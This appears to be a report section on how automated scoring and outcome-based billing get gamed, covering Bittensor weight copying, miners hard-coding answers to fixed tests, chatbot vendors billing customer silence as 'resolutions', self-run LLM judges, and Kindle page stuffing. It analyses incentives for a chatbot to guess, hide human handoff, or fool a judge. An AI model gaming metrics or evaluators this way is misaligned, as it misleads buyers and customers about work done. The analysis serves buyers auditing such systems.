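Validators who score close to the consensus earn more, and for a long time everyone could see the scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how large validators exploited this by submitting the stake-weighted median of everyone else's scores without evaluating anything themselves. Honest validators sometimes disagree with the consensus, so the copiers earned more per unit of stake. Higher returns attract more backers, which gives a copier more influence over later scores.

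New validators have difficulty judging miners honestly. On some subnets, miners ignore requests from validators with little stake, according to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, but a validator needs good results to attract stake. It can get those results by copying other validators' weights, even if it has no answers to judge.

Bittensor's main remedy resembles Zhang's encrypted scores but hides the scores for longer. Validators submit encrypted scores that stay secret for one or more periods of about 72 minutes, so a copier has only old scores to work from. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates one version of this remedy to December 2024.

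Old scores are nearly as useful to a copier as new ones if the ranking of miners rarely changes. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) tested hiding scores before that version launched, by adding a simulated copier with 5% of the stake to about two days of real data from 30 subnets. On 20 of them, hiding the scores for long enough pushed the copier's earnings per unit of stake below the median validator's. On the other ten, including subnet 1, which specialised in text, the copier still earned at least as much as the median validator when scores were hidden for most of a day.

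The copier's returns stayed above 82% of the median on all 30. At roughly 82%, a validator would do better to give up and back someone else, since validators normally keep 18% of their backers' earnings as commission. The simulation suggests that hiding scores makes copying less attractive without driving copiers out. Hiding them for longer also delays recognition of good new miners. Bittensor acknowledges on its own page that nothing can prevent copying if the rankings are too stable, and it advises owners to design tasks that demand constant improvement. That advice suits a research contest better than a hospital that wants the same kind of summary every month.

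Opentensor expects hidden scores to work only for tasks where the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as weather forecasting. For text summaries, it suggests peer prediction instead.

### Miners who exploit the scoring rule

ORO runs a subnet where miners submit shopping agents. According to ORO's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, some miners hard-coded answers to its fixed set of test problems. ORO threw those entries out, then switched to problems the agents had never seen and added a judge that checks their reasoning. It concluded that fixed benchmarks encourage memorization. The new problems work as a held-out check, but the judge's score is another metric miners can game.

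The text subnet changed its scoring rule more than once. Its operator, Macrocosmos, warns in *Language Models* that a more complex scoring method is more likely to be exploited, so it set miners against one another. According to TAO Daily's *Apex Deep Researcher*, written by the subnet's team, a validator spends about three minutes answering a prompt, while some miners get 20 seconds to answer the same one. Other miners then have to identify which answer came from the validator.

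Macrocosmos says in *SN1, Apex* that using two types of miners raised performance and reduced exploits. But a contest like this rewards answers that resemble the validator's, so a miner could do well by copying the validator's style. If the validator is wrong, a correct answer may be easier to identify as a miner's.

A later version of the subnet pays for programs instead of text. Macrocosmos' *Incentive Mechanism* describes competitions in which miners submit programs, starting with a competition to compress matrices. The subnet runs each program in a sealed environment and measures the result, and the best entry takes the whole reward until another replaces it. Measured performance is much harder to fake than a well-written answer.

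Some responses to exploits rely on people rather than formulas. Crucible Labs, a validator, asks the owner of an exploited subnet to pause registration, which stops payments to everyone on the subnet, including honest miners. The owner then has to document the exploit and the planned fix. If the owner doesn't pause registration, Crucible Labs will probably withdraw its support.

None of these changes stops a miner and a validator from colluding. To prevent this, Opentensor suggests secretly mixing in outputs whose quality is already known and penalising validators who misjudge them. As with random inspections, the rarer the tests, the larger the penalties must be. In the 2024 paper, this proposal remained future work.

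## Commercial services priced by outcome

Companies that sell customer-service chatbots now often charge by result. A shop that installs one pays a fixed fee for each conversation the chatbot "resolves", and usually nothing when the chatbot has to pass the customer to a person. The shop is the buyer, the chatbot company is the provider, and the contract is a pass-or-fail payment rule. The provider usually does the scoring, unlike in the token networks, where other participants score the answers.

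### Fin and the silent customer

The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its chatbot, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, for example by typing "Ok thanks", or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. Under Fin's terms for buyers who run it on another company's helpdesk software, Intercom assumes a resolution if the customer doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. It also charges these buyers a base fee of $49 a month, which covers the first 50 resolutions.

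Nobody checks whether the answer was right. Intercom says it charges when a frustrated customer leaves. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The conversation is normally also free if the customer asks for a person. But if the buyer has set Fin to collect information before a handover, and the customer asks for a person and then stops replying, Intercom still counts a resolution.

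Buyers can easily misunderstand these terms. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, published by Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, describes a charge that applies only when the customer confirms.

Intercom charges 99 cents if a customer goes silent after an answer from Fin, but nothing if the customer goes silent after a clarifying question. Intercom can therefore earn more when Fin guesses what a vague question means than when it asks. Suppose Fin guesses correctly half the time, and half of the customers who get a wrong answer leave without complaining. Intercom then bills 75% of these conversations, although Fin solves only 50%. Now suppose Fin asks first, and a quarter of the customers never reply. If Fin answers 80% of the others correctly, and half of those who get a wrong answer leave without complaining, Fin solves 60% of the conversations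 but Intercom bills only 67.5%. There is no evidence that Intercom tunes Fin to guess.

For sales conversations, Intercom charges $9.99 for each prospect that Fin marks as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for each one it marks as not meeting them. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, and Intercom earns ten times as much from a doubtful lead if Fin passes it.

### Zendesk adds a judge

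Zendesk, another customer-service software company, requires more than a customer's silence before it charges. Under the tiers it introduced on May 18, 2026, a language model reads the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up. If the model finds that the chatbot satisfactorily resolved the request, the conversation becomes a "verified resolution" and Zendesk charges for it. If not, it becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons* lists a price of $1.50 per automated resolution, but Zendesk refers customers to its sales staff for prices under the new tiers.

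In its press release, Zendesk describes each paid resolution as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model". TechRadar notes in *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* that the model is Zendesk's own, so the company that bills for the resolution also controls the check, even if the model may be independent of the chatbot. The model also reads only the text of the conversation, so it could confirm a resolution when the chatbot promised a refund that the customer never received.

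The same update changed the automated resolution rate that buyers see on their dashboards. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate used to include only verified resolutions and now also includes contained ones. A shop with 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are verified and 200 contained, would see its rate rise from 30% to 50% without any change in the chatbot or the bill. The separate counts are still useful. In this example, they show that the judge turned down 200 of the 500 conversations, or 40%, that a rule based on silence would have accepted.

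Several competitors have similar terms. Help Scout's *AI Resolutions Pricing* sets a fee of $0.75 if the chatbot gives an answer and the customer asks for nothing more. HubSpot has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation since April 14, 2026. It counts a conversation as resolved only if the chatbot shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as resetting a password. There must also be no qualifying handover to a person within 72 hours of the customer's last message.

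| Seller | Price per resolution | What silence after an answer means | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | Resolved | A rule, with Fin interpreting the customer's replies |
| Zendesk | $1.50 (list price) | Judged after 72 hours | Zendesk's language model |
| Help Scout | $0.75 | Resolved | A rule |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | Resolved after 72 hours, if the chatbot shared a source or acted | A rule |

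HubSpot's rule rewards attaching an article to every reply, whether or not the article helps. But for sales leads, HubSpot avoids the problem with Intercom's fees, because it counts a resolution whether the chatbot marks a lead as qualified, partly qualified or not qualified.

Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and support requests, also uses its own language model to judge resolutions. *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handover and a favorable verdict from the model for a resolution to count. For now, Atlassian presents the count of resolutions as a way to track usage and prepare for future billing.

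### When making help hard to reach pays

A rule that counts silence as success distinguishes poorly between good models and cheap ones. Suppose a good model solves 70% of problems and a cheap one 50%, and half of the customers with unsolved problems leave quietly. The provider could keep the cheap model and make it harder to reach a person, so that 80% of those customers leave quietly. The last column adds a judge that accepts every solved conversation and rejects 60% of the silent failures.

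| | Solved | Billed if silence counts | Billed with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| Cheap model | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Cheap model, person hard to reach | 50% | 90% | 66% |

At 99 cents, the good model brings in about 10 cents more per conversation than the ordinary cheap one, which would probably cover the difference in running costs for a short chat. But the cheap model with a hidden exit brings in more than either. Raising the price makes this worse, as it did with the tuned model that passed the buyer's tests. With the judge, the good model leads again by 10 percentage points, as long as the provider doesn't also learn to fool the judge.

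Buyers have some protection against this, since they can write their own rules for when Fin must hand a conversation to a person, but the provider still controls the design of the chat window. In 2025, an Intercom customer wrote on the company's forum that Intercom's support staff had confirmed the "That helped" and "Talk to Human" buttons were being phased out. Customers can still type a request for a person. The change may have had nothing to do with billing, but it removed the clearest sign that Fin had helped and the easiest way for customers to report that it hadn't.

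### When the buyer's staff step in

*Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) is a complaint from an Intercom customer that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums, where a breakdown quickly leads to a queue of unhappy visitors. When Fin gave a useless answer, the company's staff stepped in before the park or museum had asked for a person, and Intercom billed the conversation as resolved. During a server failure, each staff reply to an affected customer cost the company about a dollar.

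According to bosbeest, Intercom justified the rule by saying that buyers can cheat too. A shop could wait for Fin to answer correctly, then add a staff message to avoid the fee. The rule prevents this, but it also gives the shop a reason to leave bad advice uncorrected until the customer complains. In the thread, an Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment and passed the complaint on. Intercom's current terms still charge if a staff member joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

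Another participant suggested letting buyers override Fin for free and investigating only those who did it unusually often. This would work like the inspections in adaptive contracts, with the provider inspecting the buyer.

### How often the count was wrong

The available figures on false resolutions come from buyers who checked their own accounts. The most useful figure concerns Zendesk's automatic email replies, which suggest help articles. Under its 2024 rules, Zendesk could count a resolution if the customer clicked on a suggested article and nobody, including the buyer's own staff, replied publicly for 72 hours. A customer could write early on Thursday, open an article, find it useless and wait until Monday for an answer, by which time the ticket already counted as resolved.

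In the comments on *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (James, 2024), a buyer described trying the feature on about 100 tickets. Roughly 30% of those that Zendesk counted as resolved were not. At $1.50 per counted resolution, that works out to $2.14 per real one. A Zendesk product manager replied that more than 90% of tickets were resolved within 72 hours and that few customers had complained before. The manager later announced a study of whether to add a language-model check.

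Buyers reported worse figures in June 2024, during the trial period before the new pricing began, according to a copy of the thread under the username Shawna11 (2024). One buyer faced a charge for 2,100 resolutions in a month, of which customers had confirmed 401. The same buyer reviewed 192 resolutions from one week and judged that at least 40% would have led to a serious talk with the employee if a human had handled them. Another considered only about 10% of resolutions genuine. About a month earlier, Zendesk had acknowledged that its count included conversations in which the chatbot failed to understand the request and some that involved human staff. It had announced fixes for both.

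These numbers show that a buyer can find a large billing error by reading a week's conversations, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the industry. Buyers with accurate bills had little reason to post, and each buyer who posted used a different standard. A lack of confirmation also doesn't prove that the service failed, because many satisfied customers never say thank you.

Buyers can now check their bills more easily. Zendesk's dashboard now lists individual resolutions and the reason for each conversation's tier, Help Scout lets buyers review the conversations it bills, and Intercom explains how to find every billed conversation. A commenter in bosbeest's thread recommends exporting a month of Fin conversations, plus a week on either side, counting the "resolved" ones in which staff replied after Fin's last answer, and then checking whether Intercom cancelled the charge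 for each customer who came back. The commenter has built a tool that does this recount but sells nothing in the post.

When a customer of Intercom or Zendesk finds an error, the company that issued the bill hears the complaint. Intercom's engineers invited bosbeest to send in examples, and Zendesk refers questions to its account managers and support staff.

### Kindle Unlimited's page counts

Companies paid human authors by automated measures before they priced chatbot services that way. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, at first paid authors who used its self-publishing service a share of a monthly fund whenever a subscriber read past the first 10% of a book. This favored very short books, since a reader could pass that mark in a page or two. In July 2015, Amazon began paying about half a cent for each page read instead.

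Amazon's payment system rewarded longer books, including ones that nobody read. It relied on the furthest point a reader had reached, so some publishers put a link at the front that jumped to the back. One tap could register thousands of pages as read. Others added old stories after a short novel, a practice known as book stuffing, and encouraged readers to skip to the end.

Amazon changed the rules as the tricks spread. In February 2016, it capped payment at 3,000 pages per reader for each title, which limited a single fake reading to about $15. The cap made each trick less profitable but did not show whether anyone had read the pages. In 2018, Amazon told authors to keep bonus material to about a tenth of a book.

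Because authors shared a fixed fund, inflated page counts mostly took money from other authors. Amazon's position was the opposite of the chatbot companies' because it both paid for the text and ran the evaluator. It could therefore change the rules quickly, but that didn't make page counts a good measure of reading.

### Reputation, competition and bargaining power

Most buyers arguably don't need contracts based on scores. They can try a product before paying, since Intercom offers a 14-day free trial and Help Scout a three-month one. They can also read a sample of answers, compare competitors and leave if the service gets worse. A provider that expects years of business has a reason to keep buyers happy even if it charges by the token. During the Zendesk dispute, one buyer said competitors were already making it offers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen accept that payment for computing may remain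 the norm if providers compete mainly on performance.

Reputation works best when buyers can see that quality has dropped. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite complaints that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, the tool's creator, attributed the decline to two changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and another that set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat this as preliminary evidence that providers put in less effort when payment doesn't depend on results. It is also evidence that skilled users notice a decline and get an explanation. Other buyers may find a decline harder to see. For example, a hospital might not notice for years that its generated summaries leave out one more allergy in a thousand.

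They reply to the case for competition by arguing that the market may not stay competitive. If a few providers dominate and charge close to monopoly prices, only buyers with enough market power to set their own payment terms will get outcome-based pricing. They also describe a third possibility, in which such pricing spreads because buyers like it.

Customer service looks more like the third case, since even a small shop can pay for Fin by the resolution. But the shop can't choose what counts as a resolution. Bosbeest spent four months asking Intercom to stop charging when staff corrected Fin, and Intercom kept the rule. Bargaining power may therefore matter more for defining an outcome than for getting a price per outcome.

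Another reason such pricing is not universal, according to HubSpot, is that most AI companies can't promise consistent results. Customer service also has an unusually convenient signal that medical summaries lack, because a customer who still has a problem often comes back.

### What to ask about the evaluator

A buyer offered a price per outcome should first ask who runs the evaluator and whether that party earns more when the evaluator records a success. If the provider runs it, the buyer needs to know how often the evaluator approves failures, measured on conversations graded by people. Overall accuracy can hide this rate, since a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate if the chatbot solves 90% of problems.

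The buyer should also ask whether it will be charged when a customer stops replying, when its own staff take over a conversation, or when a customer returns through another channel. Fin's published refund covers customers who return to the same conversation, but it is unclear whether it covers those who telephone instead. The contract should specify whether the provider can change the judge or its instructions without notice, since either change can alter the price of the same work.

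Buyers should also find out what limits the total bill. Zendesk allows charges beyond the prepaid allowance by default, though buyers can switch this off. Intercom and Help Scout let buyers set a limit. One commenter on Zendesk's 2024 terms pointed out that a competitor could run up a company's bill with a script that starts and abandons conversations.

Most importantly, the buyer should ask for the right to check a random sample of billed conversations and have the bill adjusted accordingly. Reading 100 conversations at five minutes each takes about eight hours. If 30 are false resolutions, the rate across all billed conversations is probably between 22% and 40%, and a contract could reduce the month's charge by 22%. On 10,000 resolutions at 99 cents each, that would save about $2,200, far more than a day of an employee's time costs. As with the inspections in adaptive contracts, an independent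 reader would need to check the sample.
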